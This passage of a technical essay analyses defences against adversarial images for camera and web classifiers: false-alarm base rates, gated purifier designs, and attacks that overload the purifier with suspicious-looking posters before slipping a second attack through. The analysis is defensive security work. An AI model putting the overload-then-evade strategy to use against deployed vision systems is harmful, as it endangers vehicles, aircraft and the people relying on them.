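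### One real alarm in a thousand

At 30 frames a second, a pre-filter with a false-positive rate of 1% raises 1,080 false alarms an hour. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is an attack and the pre-filter catches 95% of attacks. The share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.95}{0.00001 \times 0.95 + 0.99999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.00095$$

or about one in a thousand. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, and by the earlier calibration rule, setting a threshold that strict takes over 100,000 clean images.

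Requiring five alarms in a row, as in the runway example, would nearly eliminate false alarms if they were independent, since five in a row would occur about once in ten years. But if each falsely flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 1,080 alarms come in about 108 runs an hour, averaging ten frames each, and about 71 of those runs last at least five frames.

Counting incidents instead of frames makes the ratio of real attacks to false alarms worse. If a car's camera captures a stickered sign in 110 frames as the car approaches, one attacked frame in 100,000 means one attack every 11 million frames, or about every 102 hours. Over that time the camera produces around 11,000 runs of false alarms, so fewer than one incident in 10,000 is real.

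If a person needs 30 seconds to check each frame, 1,080 alarms an hour from one camera would keep nine people busy. Grouping frames into incidents and ignoring short runs would reduce this to 71 checks an hour, which one guard could just about manage with no other duties. But a guard who has dismissed thousands of false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too. In a moving car, there is no time for a 30-second check, so the response has to be automatic. A website, however, can hold back a suspicious upload for an hour with little disruption.

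A gated design handles flagged frames better than a detector that alerts people directly, because the frames go to a purifier instead of a person. Purifying 1,080 flagged frames an hour at 1.08 seconds each takes about 19 minutes of purifier time. The system can then alert someone only if purification changes the label. A changed label doesn't confirm an attack, since purification also changes the labels of some clean images.

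Even the refusal rate of Anthropic's cascade would be high for a camera. At 0.05%, it would come to 54 refusals an hour.

### Attacks on the slow stage

An attacker may want the system to refuse or stall instead of making a mistake. Causing a refusal or stall is easier than evading the pre-filter, because the image only has to look suspicious. Random noise and pixelation set off the layer-comparison detector on many clean images, and a patterned poster beside the road might have a similar effect.

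If such a poster is in view for three seconds, the pre-filter flags 90 frames, and the purifier needs 97 seconds to clean them. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 kilometres in that time. Ordinary false alarms make the attack easier because, at a 1% false-positive rate, they already use about a third of the purifier's capacity. An attacker then only has to get another 2% or so of frames flagged to overload it, and heavy rain could have the same effect.

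The engineers can stop the queue from growing by discarding old frames and cleaning only the latest one. But the purifier cleans less than one frame a second, so most flagged frames still go unchecked, and the engineers must decide whether the system accepts or rejects them. If it accepts them, an attacker can first overload the purifier with a poster and then get a second, otherwise detectable attack through. If it rejects them all, the poster alone forces the fallback. That is usually the smaller risk for a car that can slow down safely, but it may not be for an aircraft close to the runway.

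A website faces a similar problem on a larger scale. With the invented figures above, a flagged upload takes 217 times as much computation as an accepted one. An attacker who sends 10,000 noisy pictures uses three hours of purifier time. The website can at least limit uploads per account or charge for them, which a camera on a public road can't do.

### Reasons to install one anyway

The best-supported advantage of a pre-filter is that it stops careless attacks, such as standard ones that people download, though it may still let through simple tricks like the cropped logos in the phishing study.

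A pre-filter can deter some attackers. Learning about the detector takes time, skill and perhaps a copy of the product, so some will give up or choose another target. But the extra computation is usually small. In the web-shop tests, the ordinary attacks took 60 to 100 optimisation steps and the informed attack took another 60. Attackers can also prepare for a filter they don't know about. On text photographs, an agent behind strong JPEG compression answered 66.9% correctly when the attacks had been built to survive only mild compression. Adding one attack built for a wider range of compression lowered this to 57.1%.

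In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) argues from large-scale experiments that attackers have a computational advantage over defenders because they can often generate adversarial examples in linear time. The defender must also run the detector on every frame in every car to counter a sticker that the attacker designed only once.

Alarms also create a record of attempted attacks, which few operators have today. Operators can use it to see when someone starts probing a system, and investigators can examine its images after an accident. When only one alarm in a thousand is real, however, someone has to sort through the record to find it.

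Saving computation is a good reason to gate the purifier when the operator can't run it on every frame and would otherwise have to do without it. The gated design fails against 14.5% of fixed attacks and 74% of informed ones, a clear improvement over an undefended classifier, which fails against nearly all of them. If the operator can tolerate rejecting 5% of clean frames, the pre-filter with a fallback is safer than the gated design and uses less computation. An operator who can purify every frame gives up a lot of protection by adding a gate.

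An operator who chooses a gated design can reduce the harm from the floor by also sending the purifier a random sample of accepted frames, which the attacker can't predict. If the system samples 1% of accepted frames, and a stickered sign appears in 110 of them, there is a 67% chance that the purifier processes at least one of those 110. This adds about 11 milliseconds per frame to the average processing time, and the purifier may still get the sampled frame wrong or finish too late to prevent an accident. But the sample gives the operator some evidence about what the pre-filter accepts, which its alarms can't provide.
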